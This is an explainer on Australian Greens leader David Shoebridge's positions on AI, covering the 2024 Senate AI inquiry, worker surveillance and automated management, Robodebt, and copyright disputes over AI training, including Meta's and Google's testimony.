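# David Shoebridge on AI, Workers' Rights and Creators' Copyright

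## Who is David Shoebridge, and what part has he played in Australia's AI debate?

David Shoebridge is the leader of the Australian Greens, a left-wing environmentalist party, and a senator for New South Wales. He won his seat in the Senate, the upper house of Australia's federal Parliament, at the 21 May 2022 election, according to OpenAustralia's *Senator David Shoebridge*. In the AI debate, he argues that workers need enforceable rights when employers use software to manage or watch them, and that artists, writers and performers need enforceable rights when companies build AI models from their work.

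David Shoebridge was deputy chair of a Senate inquiry into AI in 2024, and by August 2025 he was the Greens' spokesperson on digital rights. In the Australian Greens' *Productivity report fails community and culture by listening only to big business* (2025), he accused the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, of using over-optimistic financial forecasts to avoid proper rules for AI. On 7 September 2026 the party explicitly added AI to his role, making him its first dedicated AI spokesperson. In *Greens welcome Vanessa Bleyer to federal team, announce portfolios to defend nature*, the party tied the new role to public worry that AI will put people out of work and push up inflation.

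Three weeks later, on 30 September, an internal party vote chose Shoebridge as leader, with Senator Steph Hodgins-May as his deputy. Larissa Waters had stepped down because of ill health, Michael West's *Greens reveal new leader after former head steps down* (2026) reported. Shoebridge kept the AI portfolio, alongside foreign affairs, defence, home affairs and justice, but he leads with other issues. In an early interview as leader, for The Queenslander's *New Greens leader ‘angry’ on behalf of everyday workers* (2026), he talked mostly about tax, backed by government data showing that more than 1,000 companies, including technology giants, paid none in 2025.

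### How the 2024 inquiry worked

A select committee is a small group of senators whom the Senate appoints to look into one subject. It invites written submissions from anyone with an interest, then calls some of those people and organisations to public hearings, where senators question them as witnesses. A witness who cannot answer on the spot takes the question "on notice" and replies in writing later. The committee then publishes a report with recommendations.

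The Senate set up the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. Its terms of reference, which the Australian Senate's *Introduction and background* reproduces, covered trends in the technology, bias and error, foreign approaches to regulation, the growth of an Australian AI industry, threats to democracy, and the environment. They did not mention copyright or working conditions, but both came up in evidence and took up much of the final report's long chapter on industry, business and workers.

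Six senators sat on the committee at any one time. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party was chair and Shoebridge was deputy chair. The other members were James McGrath and Linda Reynolds from the Coalition, the conservative opposition alliance; David Pocock, an independent; and a second Labor senator, Fatima Payman until Lisa Darmanin replaced her on 4 July 2024. Another Labor senator, Varun Ghosh, took part without being a full member. Labor's two members could not outvote the other four, so the report needed support from outside the government, which came from Shoebridge and Pocock.

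The committee was originally to report by 19 September 2024. It published an interim report on AI and elections in October, and the Senate gave it until 26 November for the final one so that it could see what AI did to the American presidential election. (Not much, the committee concluded.) By then it had received 245 public submissions and held six days of hearings. The witness list in the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) is broad:

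| Hearing in 2024 | Place | Some of the witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Canberra | The national science agency CSIRO, the Chief Scientist, the Human Rights Commissioner, the Australian Electoral Commission |
| 21 May | Sydney | The corporate regulator ASIC, the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the Tech Council of Australia |
| 16 July | Canberra | The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (a union), the Australian Association of Voice Actors, Adobe, the Law Council of Australia |
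| 17 July | Canberra | Atlassian and smaller Australian software firms, academics, nurses' and doctors' organisations |
| 16 August | Canberra | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, two AI safety organisations, government departments |
| 11 September | Canberra | Meta |

Unions, actors and musicians spoke before the large American companies, which helped the senators because they already had a list of complaints to put to the companies.

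The Australian Senate's *Additional Documents* lists 59 sets of written answers, 22 of which respond to questions from Shoebridge, alone or with colleagues. He questioned CSIRO about AI standards, and the Attorney-General's Department about privacy law and a software tool for separating couples. He also questioned Google, Microsoft and Meta on a range of matters, and asked Meta about its training of AI on Australians' Facebook and Instagram posts. These exchanges took place between May and September 2024, so the companies' answers describe their products and practices at that time and are not evidence of what they do in late 2026.

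### What the committee could and could not do

The final report made 13 non-binding recommendations. They included treating AI that affects people's rights at work as high-risk, and making developers disclose and pay for the copyrighted works they use. A committee can publish its findings and embarrass a government, but only Parliament can make a law, and in practice a government with a majority in the lower house decides which bills can become law.

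This inquiry is a fair example. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the report. The committee's first recommendation was a dedicated law on high-risk AI covering the whole economy. *From patchwork to playbook*, by Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Clayton Utz, notes that the government has since ruled out a single framework of that kind. Some Senate inquiries have had more effect. The encyclopedia article *Australian Senate committees* says a 2006 inquiry contributed to a government's decision to drop a contentious migration bill, and another helped bring about a large increase in mental health funding.

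Committee members who are not fully satisfied with a report can attach their own statement to it. Members who broadly accept the report but want more, or something different, write additional comments, while those who reject its conclusions or a substantial part of them write a dissenting report. The 2024 report includes both, and in places their positions are closer than the labels suggest.

Shoebridge signed the additional comments for the Australian Greens. He called it "a little disappointing" that his colleagues had not proposed an overall strategy to bring Australia into line with the UK, Europe or California. He argued that concentrating on high-risk AI left out everyday uses, many of which are good but none of which are free of risk. He added four recommendations, which the committee did not adopt: a national AI strategy, guidance against unfair contracts in the creative industries,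 a limit on automated decisions, and a plan for the environmental effects of data centres.

McGrath and Reynolds wrote the dissent, *Dissenting report*. They wanted an AI Act only as a last resort, to fill gaps that amending existing laws could not, and they opposed the recommendation on high-risk AI at work outright because they thought the red tape would reduce productivity. But they supported the committee's call for further consultation on paying creators, and they agreed that workplace safety law should cover AI where it poses a real danger to health or safety. In 2024, Shoebridge was therefore further from the Coalition on employment than on copyright.

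### Automated decision-making

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make all or most of a decision about a person, with little or no human judgement. The software need not be AI. Australia's best-known case, the welfare scheme known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic. It averaged people's annual income across the year, compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight, and raised debts against them where the two did not match. Many of those people owed nothing, and a royal commission later examined how it happened. The committee used a wider definition that covered any automated step in a decision: gathering facts, guiding an official through the law, making an interim assessment, or recommending an outcome that a person then approves. The wider definition matters because a manager who clicks "accept" on whatever the software proposes is formally the decision-maker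 but may have decided very little.

The committee recommended that people be able to ask for meaningful information about how largely automated decisions that seriously affect them are made. It also wanted a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to monitor them. Shoebridge supported this and went further, proposing that software decide without human intervention only where the people concerned would be better off. Presumably, a computer could then approve a payment by itself but not refuse or cut one. He did not say whether private employers would have to meet the same test or only government agencies. He also did not say who would judge "better off" where a decision helps one person at another's expense, as when shifts are allocated.

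### Why AI training raises copyright questions

Companies train AI models to learn patterns from enormous collections of text, images, sound and video. They normally have to copy this material first, often straight from the internet and, as McGrath and Reynolds complained, without checking whether somebody owns it. Copyright is in large part a right to control copying. The owner of a book or recording can let others reproduce it, for a fee or for free, or refuse. A company that copies a protected work without permission therefore needs an exception in the law, and these exceptions differ between countries.

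The United States has a flexible copyright exception called fair use. A court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was taken and the effect on the market for the original. Because the test is open-ended, American AI companies can argue that it covers training, a use nobody had in mind when Congress wrote it. Australia's Copyright Act 1968 has no equivalent. Its "fair dealing" exceptions apply only to purposes that Parliament has listed, such as research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. Training a commercial model is not on the list, so a company that copied works in Australia to train one would have to show that the copying fit a listed purpose and was fair. Copying done overseas is a harder question because the Act governs what people do in Australia, and companies train most large models elsewhere.

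The committee's recommendations refer to the "unprecedented theft" of creative workers' output by multinational technology companies, which is much blunter language than a court would use. Knox (2024), in *Australian Writers Guild backs recommendations on AI*, reported that the committee also called the practice unlawful. That was the view of a majority of senators after hearing evidence. It carries political weight, but it did not settle whether any particular company had infringed copyright.

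### What he called for in September 2026

The Australian Greens (2026) published a statement from Shoebridge on the day he took on the AI portfolio. He said responsibility for AI is scattered across government and a muddle of different laws, and that the response has been "incoherent and slow". He wanted a Minister for AI and an AI Act that would put people and the planet ahead of the profits of large technology companies. He also wanted the federal government to press for ethical AI that Australians own and control. He said foreign companies now control the infrastructure at every level, while Australia supplies land, energy and water and misses out on the profits.

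Shoebridge's demand for Australian-owned AI has some mainstream backing. The 2024 committee recommended more support for home-grown AI capability, and even the Coalition dissenters agreed that it was important. He disagrees with the government in wanting an AI Act. The government plans a new Office of AI, mandatory Australian standards and legislation in early 2027, but no single law for the whole economy.

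In his short statement, Shoebridge did not say which uses an AI Act would cover, what the penalties would be or who would enforce it, and he mentioned neither workers nor copyright. Greens policy from the 2025 election gives a little more detail. The Parliamentary Budget Office's *Summary of proposal* describes an independent regulator of digital rights, which would require impact assessments for AI that could harm the public and establish who is accountable when a system goes wrong. Shoebridge has since personally called for an independent regulator with strong statutory powers. His 2024 comments and separate public statements are a better guide to what he wants for workers and creators.

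### Left off the 2026 joint committee

On 20 August 2026 both houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on AI. The Coalition had proposed it, and Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) welcomed the government's support in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. The committee's remit includes jobs, whether existing laws are adequate, and the use of Australian creative work to train AI. Submissions closed on 14 September, and the final report was due by 30 November.

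Shoebridge has no seat on the committee, and he has complained that the government refused him one. According to *Stop the Stitch Up* (2026), a petition hosted by the campaigning organisation GetUp, Labor and Coalition members dominate the committee and the only independent is Kate Chaney, a member of the lower house. The petition voices a suspicion that the two big parties had already decided the findings, but its only evidence is the tight timetable. Chaney has herself criticised the government, accusing it in June of a "passive, hands-off approach" to AI.

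How the members were chosen is unclear. Hastie and his colleagues gave no criteria when they announced the committee. Four days later, Webb and colleagues wrote that its members would come from the government and the opposition and that the details were still being settled. The claim that the refusal was deliberate therefore rests on Shoebridge's word. The refusal was not general practice, since he sits on other joint committees, including the one on human rights. In an undated release, *Labor Greens reject inquiry into Artificial Intelligence*, Coalition senator James McGrath complained that the Greens had joined Labor to vote down an earlier Coalition motion for a joint committee on AI.

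The Senate numbers probably explain part of it. The Greens have held the sole balance of power there since the May 2025 election, as The Nightly's *Australian news and politics live* reported, so Labor can pass a bill with their support alone. When Labor and the Coalition agree, as they did on this committee, Labor does not need the Greens' votes. Shoebridge has no vote on what the joint committee recommends, but he could have considerable influence over the AI legislation planned for 2027 if the Coalition opposes it.

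## What protections does he seek for workers when employers use AI?

Most of the detail on worker protections comes from Shoebridge's party and the committee he helped lead, not from his own statements. The Greens have policies on consultation, surveillance and automated management (software that allocates shifts, sets targets, rates performance or recommends discipline). The 2024 committee made three recommendations on AI at work. Shoebridge added four of his own. Only one of these, a limit on automated decisions, directly concerns how workers are treated, and he probably wrote it with government agencies in mind.

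### Consultation before AI is introduced

Employers can introduce an AI system without explaining to staff what it does. Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney told the 2024 committee that workers in nursing, retail and the public service were "invisible bystanders", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*. The shop workers' union, the SDA, said that when employers move rosters onto an app, casual staff who need extra shifts have to keep checking it in their own time, and people with children or sick relatives lose the chance to discuss a change before it happens.

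In *The Greens' 10 standards for better workplace laws* (2025), the party called for employers to involve workers before, during and after the introduction of new technology. The Australian Greens' *Digital Rights* proposes an AI Workplace Change Division inside the national workplace tribunal, which it calls by its old name, Fair Work Australia (now the Fair Work Commission). The division could review and amend "high-impact" proposals for AI at work, which goes much further than consultation. The Parliamentary Budget Office costed it with a start date of 1 July 2026. The Greens do not define "high-impact" or say whether an employer would have to wait for approval.

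The committee asked for much less than Shoebridge did. Its Recommendation 7 was that the government consult workers, unions and employers about whether AI at work needs further regulation. It put no duty on employers. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union body, nevertheless claimed in *Unions welcome plans to protect workers from AI misuse* (2024) that the report "establishes consultation rights for workers". Recommendation 6 comes closest to such a right. It would apply work health and safety law to AI, and that law already obliges employers to consult staff about health risks. McGrath and Reynolds, the Coalition senators, supported Recommendation 7 but opposed forcing private businesses to consult employees about how they innovate with AI.

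Some evidence suggests that consultation helps. The ACTU told the committee that workplaces that had union representatives, works councils or safety committees when they adopted AI were less likely to report hazards such as noise and heavy loads. This is only a correlation, and employers who consult may run safer workplaces anyway. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, the state's union body, also described British manufacturers who rushed into automation, laid people off and had to rehire them months later.

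The federal government agrees that consultation is useful but has not committed to a new duty. In its March 2026 response to a separate House of Representatives inquiry into digital workplaces, the Australian Government (2026) listed the existing duties. Employers must consult over changes to rosters or hours, significant workplace changes, and the dismissal of 15 or more people for economic or technological reasons.

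The current duty to consult workers can start too late. Under the standard clause in Australia's industry awards, which set minimum pay and conditions, employers must consult on major change once they have made a "definite decision". By then they may have signed the software contract. Unions want consultation before the final decision, and some have proposed a right to refuse AI altogether. The Minerals Council of Australia, the mining industry's lobby group, attacked both ideas in *Proposals to use AI to expand union control in the workplace* (2025). The Greens' plan would let the tribunal, not unions, change an employer's proposal.

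A dispute at National Australia Bank shows why staff want to know more about their employers' use of AI. In November 2026 the ACTU's secretary, Melissa Donnelly, told the joint committee that the bank had just announced 2,500 job cuts and would not tell the union whether AI was involved. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reported that the bank's chief executive then denied a connection in the media. The case is weak evidence that AI is destroying jobs, but it does show that employees struggle to find out whether AI is behind job cuts. Donnelly wanted enforceable rights and a regulator with real powers. The committee's recommendation later that month that the government "encourage" earlier consultation, reported in Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, would not bind employers.

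### Limits on workplace surveillance

Employers have always monitored their staff, and some monitoring is useful, such as tracking miners underground in case of an accident. AI makes it cheap to watch everyone all the time and draw conclusions from the data. In *Surveillance Creep*, Farthing, Sacher and colleagues (2026) describe how Safetrac, a Victorian training company, reportedly put monitoring software on the laptops of people working from home. Supervisors could turn on the microphones without the workers' knowledge. The software recorded for up to ten hours a day over two months and could pick up family conversations. Farthing and her colleagues link unreasonable surveillance to stress, accidents and discrimination, and warn that it can deter people from joining a union.

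In their party policy, the Greens identify employer surveillance as a key concern, but their concrete proposals are general data rules that would limit what businesses can collect and store and require explicit, informed, opt-in consent. Shoebridge's own 2024 recommendations did not include a limit on workplace surveillance.

I doubt consent would do much at work.

Farthing and colleagues object to current law's heavy reliance on consent, because a worker who refuses to be monitored may lose the job, and a new employee who ticks "I agree" on the first day has technically opted in. They prefer a rule that employers handle personal information fairly and reasonably whether or not the worker has agreed. The test would depend on the employer's purpose, the effect on workers and whether the monitoring is proportionate. This rule would protect employees better than the Greens' version.

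The 2024 committee called some uses of AI at work "invasive and dehumanising" but ran out of time to consider new surveillance rights and left that question to the House inquiry. The Coalition senators thought some witnesses had exaggerated, and rejected the Victorian unions' claim that monitoring keystrokes and emails is incompatible with fundamental rights.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how common surveillance is. Unions NSW's *Surging worker anxiety about artificial intelligence* reports the results of a survey of 1,507 New South Wales workers by the polling firm RedBridge in mid-January 2026. The other surveys below come from Farthing and colleagues' review.

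| Sponsor and year | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Unions NSW, 2026 | 1,507 NSW workers | 29% said AI or automated systems monitored them in ways that felt intrusive |
| Minderoo Foundation, 2026 | More than 2,000 Australians | 9% knew of monitoring technology in their own workplace |
| Finance Sector Union, 2025 | More than 1,000 finance workers | 50% reported high or very high surveillance |
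| National Tertiary Education Union, 2024 | 455 Victorian members | 53% reported surveillance |
| Victorian Trades Hall Council, 2024 | Its members | 61% knew of surveillance at work; 81% said nobody had discussed it with them |

The gap between 9% and 61% is too wide for these surveys to be measuring the same thing. Union members who worry about surveillance are probably more likely to answer a union's survey about it, while the Minderoo figure leaves out people whose employers watch them without their knowledge. RedBridge's sample was broader than the unions' own, but Unions NSW released the results without the question wording or sampling method, while it was pressing politicians for new rules. RedBridge's finding that 69% of workers support tougher regulation deserves the same caution.

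### What the states are doing

The federal government says surveillance at work is generally a matter for the states and territories. Victoria's Labor government promised the country's toughest laws on 20 July 2026, in the Premier of Victoria's *Big Tech Must Stop Spying On Workers At Work* (2026). Employers would have to tell workers about monitoring, consult them before introducing or changing it, and have a legitimate purpose. They could collect biometric data, such as fingerprints or face scans, only if there were no less intrusive option. The plan would also restrict the use of AI to read emotions or track bathroom breaks, and let workers see surveillance data used in decisions about their jobs. The laws' effect would depend largely on the exceptions. Fatigue monitoring for truck drivers is easy to justify, but "legitimate purpose" could cover a great deal. The proposals were not yet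 law when the union safety site OHS Reps described them in *Federal and Victorian governments announce laws against intrusive workplace surveillance*.

New South Wales's Workplace Surveillance Act, passed in 2005, relies largely on notifying workers that they are being monitored. In February 2026 the state added the Digital Work Systems Act, which treats harmful software as a safety problem. Employers must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that work allocated by an algorithm, AI or an online platform does not endanger workers' health. They must consider excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, unreasonable surveillance and unlawful discrimination. Union officials with entry permits who suspect a breach can also demand help to inspect a system, with 48 hours' notice, according to OHS Reps' *NSW passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*.

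Only the provisions connected with preparing guidelines commenced when the Act received assent on 18 February, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. The law firm Holding Redlich explains that the main duties begin on a date the state government proclaims, and that union inspections begin at least a month after the regulator publishes its first guidelines.

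Business groups objected mainly to the inspections. Bran Black, chief executive of the Business Council of Australia, said the bill "should have never passed" and complained of "intrusive union access" to digital documents, according to Mondaq. Celia Antonovsky, who chairs the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, criticised the bill on the grounds that fatigue and psychological injury are the same risks whether a person or a machine assigns the work.

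### Rules for automated management

In the best-known Australian dispute, workers at distribution centres run by the supermarket chain Woolworths took industrial action in 2024 over an algorithmic system that set and monitored their productivity targets. Their union called the pressure unsafe and unfair, according to OHS Reps' *NSW proposes regulation of workplace AI*. In the RedBridge survey, 30% of workers said automated systems had led to targets that felt unrealistic or unfair, and 29% reported decisions about their work that they could not understand or question. These are workers' impressions, and some may have blamed software for a target that a manager chose.

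The Greens' proposed tribunal division would also deal with these systems. The committee instead turned to the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that the government had proposed in September 2024. In Recommendation 5, it said the definition of high-risk AI should clearly include AI that affects people's rights at work. Likely examples were software that screens CVs, evaluates performance, or draws up rosters without regard to an employee's caring duties.

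McGrath and Reynolds complained about red tape, arguing that not every use of AI by people at work is high-risk and that a blanket label would distract from the real dangers. The recommendation was narrower than that, since it covered only AI that affects workers' rights. But the committee gave them some reason to worry. The government thought software that pre-fills payroll information was probably low-risk, and the committee objected that a mistake could leave someone underpaid. By that reasoning, a lot of ordinary office software would count as high-risk.

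The Coalition senators also cited forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy. Those forecasts cover AI as a whole and do not estimate how much Recommendation 5 would reduce these gains.

Recommendation 5 has lost much of its purpose because the government dropped the planned law it was meant to shape. In March 2026 the government held that existing laws apply and that employers remain responsible for what their software does. It also relied on research that found little large-scale job loss so far, although that research assessed the capabilities of GPT-4, a model from 2023. On 10 November 2026 the Prime Minister announced mandatory AI protections and a dedicated regulator. The ACTU welcomed this in *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, but stressed that workers need protection from the way employers use AI as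 well as from the companies that develop it.

Recommendation 6, on work health and safety law, has fared better. That law makes employers look for and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt, and lets workers stop work when they face serious and immediate danger. Unions, local AI companies and workplace lawyers all liked the recommendation. Even the Coalition senators gave it qualified support, and New South Wales has adopted a version. The federal government says safety law already covers AI, and a national review has been considering whether the law needs to change.

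But a decision can be unfair without making anyone ill. If software wrongly ranks a warehouse worker as the least productive and the company dismisses her, safety law may not help. Discrimination law might, if she can link the dismissal to an attribute such as her sex or disability, but she may never learn how the software ranked her. Michael Harmer, a workplace lawyer whom the committee quoted, suggested that employers should have to take reasonable steps to ensure fairness as well as safety.

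### Robodebt and the "better off" rule

In Recommendation 3 of his additional comments for the Australian Greens, Shoebridge called for a "better off" limit on decisions made by software alone, citing public mistrust after Robodebt.

Robodebt averaged a person's annual income over 26 fortnights, but entitlements depended on actual earnings in each fortnight, which cannot be established from an average. Suppose somebody earned $26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. They truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but averaging made it look as if they had hidden $1,000 a fortnight. They then had to find old payslips to prove otherwise, or face a debt. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful, and it later repaid hundreds of millions of dollars.

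Shoebridge's rule would have stopped a computer from raising these debts by itself. But an official could have followed the rule and still approved every one of these unlawful debts using the same bad arithmetic.

The same problem arises at work, where a rostering system might approve leave automatically and also flag staff for dismissal. The system could approve leave without a human because the employee asked for it and is better off, but refusing leave would need a human. Flagging someone for dismissal is far more serious, yet the rule might not apply because a manager makes the final decision. The manager's involvement offers little protection if they have two minutes to review thirty names and no explanation of the scores. The rule needs to define human intervention so that the manager must understand the case and have the authority to reject the software's advice.

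It also needs a baseline. If an employee asks for ten days' leave and the system immediately grants six, she is better off than before she asked, but worse off than if her manager would have approved all ten. If the system gives the last available leave in December to whoever applies first, it helps that person at the expense of a colleague who needed the time to look after a child. The recommendation does not settle whether the colleague is a subject of the decision.

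Shoebridge also did not say who would decide whether an AI system leaves everyone better off. An employer would have an interest in finding that its own system does. Australian workplace law has a useful model in the "better off overall" test, which the Fair Work Commission applies to enterprise agreements (collective deals on pay and conditions), using the relevant award as the baseline. A similar test could work for rostering, but the commission could hardly examine every shift, so it would have to approve the system's rules in advance and hear complaints afterwards.

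Recommendation 3 applies to private employers only by inference. Shoebridge addressed it to the federal government and justified it by the need to restore trust in the government's own use of automation. The Australian Government answered it on that basis in its response to the Senate report. It promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in public services, with safeguards but no "better off" test. Separately, from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of largely automated decisions they make that affect people's rights or interests. This will be of limited help to employees because the Act largely exempts private employers' handling of staff records.

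Other proposals apply to employers more clearly. The House inquiry recommended banning AI from making final decisions without human oversight, especially in human resources, according to IDM's *AI in the Workplace*. InnovationAus' *Committee calls for sweeping changes to workplace AI rules* reported that business lobbyists said some of the inquiry's recommendations would increase union power and stifle innovation. Victoria's plan would require a human to review any significant automated decision that uses surveillance data and affects a worker's rights. Shoebridge's rule would be stricter in one respect, since it would require a human for even a minor decision against a worker. But Victoria's is easier to apply because an employer has to judge whether a decision is significant, without working out whether everyone it affects is better off.

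## Why does he object to AI companies training on people's work without consent or payment?

Shoebridge objects to AI training for much the same reason he objects to AI at work. In both cases, a large company decides how to use something personal, and people have little say and often do not know. He has talked more about privacy and unfair contracts than about copyright, where he mostly supported the 2024 committee's recommendations. The Greens' bluntest recent statement on copyright came from another senator, Sarah Hanson-Young, who said in the Australian Greens' *Australia Cannot Become a Dumping Ground for Big AI* (2026) that AI companies that want copyrighted material should "pay for it like everyone else does".

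### Meta's evidence on 11 September 2024

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent its global privacy director, Melinda Claybaugh, to the inquiry's last hearing. Tony Sheldon, the Labor chair, asked her whether the company had used Australians' posts from as far back as 2007 to train its AI. "We have not done that," she replied. Shoebridge challenged this, saying Meta had taken every photo and all the text people had posted publicly on either platform since 2007, unless they had deliberately made the posts private. "Correct," she said. Evans (2024) reported the exchange for the ABC in *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts*.

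The admission should not have been news, because Meta had said in 2023 that it trained on publicly shared photos and text, according to Information Age's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI*. Claybaugh may have thought Sheldon meant all posts, public or private, but her first answer was still misleading.

She also said that Meta did not use data from the accounts of people under 18, only "public photos posted by people over 18" (Kyabram Free Press, *Meta admits scraping Aussie data to train AI tools*). When Sheldon asked about public photos of his children on his own account, she conceded that Meta would use them. She could not say whether Meta had trained on posts that adult users had made as children, such as the teenage photos of someone who joined Facebook at 14 in 2010 and was 28 by the time of the hearing. UTS (2024) pointed out that the public had to take Meta's word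 for all these exclusions, because no law required the company to reveal what data it used.

Meta let Europeans opt out of the training but not Australians. Claybaugh said this was because of an unresolved question about how European privacy law applies to AI training, and Meta had paused the launch of its AI products in Europe. Australians could set their posts to private instead, but this is a poor substitute for an illustrator or a small business that needs the public to see its posts, and it does not remove anything from a model already trained on them. Brookes reported in *Meta admits scraping Australian users’ posts to train AI* that Meta's representatives also accepted that users were not reading the 20,000-word privacy policy that described the training.

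Shoebridge concluded that Australians' data would have had the same protection if Australia had the same laws. He had a point, because the same company treated two groups of customers differently and said the law was the reason. But an opt-out protects only people who use it, and those who have not read the privacy policy may not know they can opt out.

Meta may have changed its practice since that hearing. Parliament passed a first round of privacy reforms in 2024, but in March 2026 the Attorney-General was still working on a modernised Privacy Act.

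### Privacy, contract and copyright

The exchange proved that Meta had trained on Australians' public posts and had let them refuse only by hiding those posts. It did not prove that Meta had broken the law, and it has little bearing on copyright, because the senators were asking about personal data that users had given to a platform under its terms of service.

Suppose a mother pays a photographer for a portrait of her daughter and posts it publicly on Facebook. The photographer's contract says he keeps the copyright. Three people now have reason to object to Meta training on the picture:

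- The daughter's objection is about privacy. It is her face, she never agreed to this use, and it makes no difference who owns the photo.
- The mother's objection is about contract. She accepted terms that let the platform use what she posts, and the dispute is over whether those terms stretch to training AI.
- The photographer's objection is about copyright. Meta copied his work, and the mother could not license rights she did not have.

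If the mother had taken the picture herself, she would own the copyright but would also have licensed the photo to Meta, so her copyright claim would depend largely on what the terms allow.

The remedies differ too. A stronger Privacy Act might help the daughter, but it would do nothing for a novelist whose book contains no personal information. A licensing scheme would pay the novelist and perhaps the photographer, but the daughter probably wants Meta to leave her face alone, not pay her a few cents for it. Shoebridge's comments after the Meta hearing were about privacy, so they are weak support for any particular copyright reform.

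### What the companies said about books, music and recordings

Sheldon, not Shoebridge, did most of the reported questioning on copyright. When Google and Microsoft appeared on 16 August 2024, Shoebridge pressed them on emissions. He told Google that AI content such as a giraffe running through a jungle eating a Vegemite sandwich took a lot of energy and had little social use, according to The Daily Telegraph's *Senators Question Amazon on Worker Treatment and AI Development Transparency*. Google's representative thought the example showed the imagination that the tools unlock. Shoebridge and Sheldon also sent Adobe, the design software company, questions about image licensing and deepfakes.

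Google was the most forthcoming on copyright. Lucinda Longcroft, its regional director of government affairs, conceded that it trained on copyrighted work without permission or payment, according to the Parliament of Australia. Google declined to say whether it trained on YouTube and YouTube Music. Amazon's head of public policy, Matt Levey, told the hearing that he did not know whether the company trained on Australian work from Audible, Kindle and Prime Video, an answer that the Australian Society of Authors found "galling". Amazon later told Sheldon in writing that it does not disclose specific sources.

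Meta told Sheldon in writing that it had used so much data that nobody could know whether a given item was under copyright. This is partly fair, because copyright arises automatically, Australia has no copyright register, and no company could check the ownership of billions of web pages one by one. But a company knows whether it has downloaded a collection of books, and Meta was then facing lawsuits in the United States over a database of more than 200,000 pirated books, up to 18,000 of them Australian. The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance (MEAA), the union for actors and journalists, had asked only for public summaries of training datasets, which takes much less work than listing every item.

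Google's Tulsee Doshi defended keeping the company's training data secret, citing users' privacy, intellectual property and competitiveness. The committee thought this hypocritical, since Google was protecting its own intellectual property while refusing to reveal whose work it had taken. A company's choice of training data does have commercial value, but the company could protect that value and still let a regulator inspect the list in confidence.

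Sheldon used the angriest language. He called the companies pirates and accused them of pillaging Australian culture, and Firstpost's *Australia blasts Amazon, Google, Meta for recklessly stealing data, creativity to train* also attributed the charge of "piracy" to him. People sometimes attribute these remarks to the whole committee, or to Shoebridge as its deputy chair.

### The companies' case for training on public material

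Nicole Foster, Amazon Web Services' global director of AI policy, gave the inquiry the best argument for the companies. A student infringes copyright by photocopying a textbook to avoid buying it, but not by reading it, taking notes and applying the knowledge elsewhere. Foster thought training was more like reading, and suggested that Australia be flexible about what goes into a model and strict about what comes out, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives should be 'terrified' their work is being used to train* (2024). Her argument fits the old principle that copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts, ideas or style. Any one book also contributes very little to a large model, which need not produce anything resembling that book.

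The companies also argued that strict rules would make AI worse for Australians. Copyright generally lasts for 70 years after the author's death, and Longcroft said a model trained only on older works would have gaps and biases about modern events and social issues. Foster, a Canadian, warned that American and Chinese technology could leave out the culture of smaller countries. The Schools and TAFE Copyright Advisory Group, which represents educators, agreed that Australian copyright law was holding back AI.

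Meta (2025) told the Productivity Commission that AI could bring Australia US$53 billion to US$127 billion in economic benefits by 2034, citing a Deloitte study that Meta had commissioned. Like the forecasts the Coalition senators cited, this estimate covers AI as a whole, not the cost of paying for training material.

The cinematographers' society and the guilds for writers, screen editors and production designers replied that training involves copying a work before the model learns anything from it. This is a good answer to Foster, because her student already has the textbook, presumably from a shop or a library. A company that downloads thousands of pirated books is more like a student who photocopies the textbook, whatever its model learns afterwards. A company that copies pages anyone can read for free has a better moral case, though not necessarily a better legal one.

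The student is also only one person, while a model can produce cheap books in any quantity. The Australian Society of Authors told the committee that this would lower the price of human-written books. The Australian Copyright Council, which advises creators and their organisations, doubted that a court would call copying "fair" when the resulting product competes with the original.

In one survey, 94% of responding Australian Writers' Guild members expected AI to harm their livelihoods, and in another, 82% of music creators said it might stop them making a living from their work. These surveys recorded fears rather than actual losses, and not all creators reject the technology. In a survey the MEAA cited, 22% of its members already used AI at work, and 43% of composers told Creative Australia, the government's arts agency, that AI would increase their chances to earn.

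The committee called the cultural argument "farcical", because companies do not invest billions in AI as philanthropy. Their motive is commercial, but a model trained on Australian books can still serve Australians better. The stronger reply is that if Australian work is so useful, the companies should be willing to pay for it. The Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees for writers and artists, said plenty of material was already available on fair terms.

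### The committee's recommendations on copyright

The committee made three recommendations on creative work. In Recommendation 8, it asked the government to keep consulting creators and rights holders through the Copyright and AI Reference Group, a forum run by the Attorney-General's Department. It went further in Recommendation 9, calling on the government to make developers reveal the copyrighted works in their training data, license them appropriately and pay for them. In Recommendation 10, it sought urgent consultation on paying creators for commercial AI outputs that draw on their work.

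In practice, disclosure has to come first, because an author can't negotiate a fee or sue if she can't find out whether a company has copied her novel. But the committee did not say how detailed the disclosure should be, or whether it should cover models that companies had already trained overseas. Although it spoke of "theft", it left open whether the practice was already illegal, writing that if it "is not already unlawful, then it should be".

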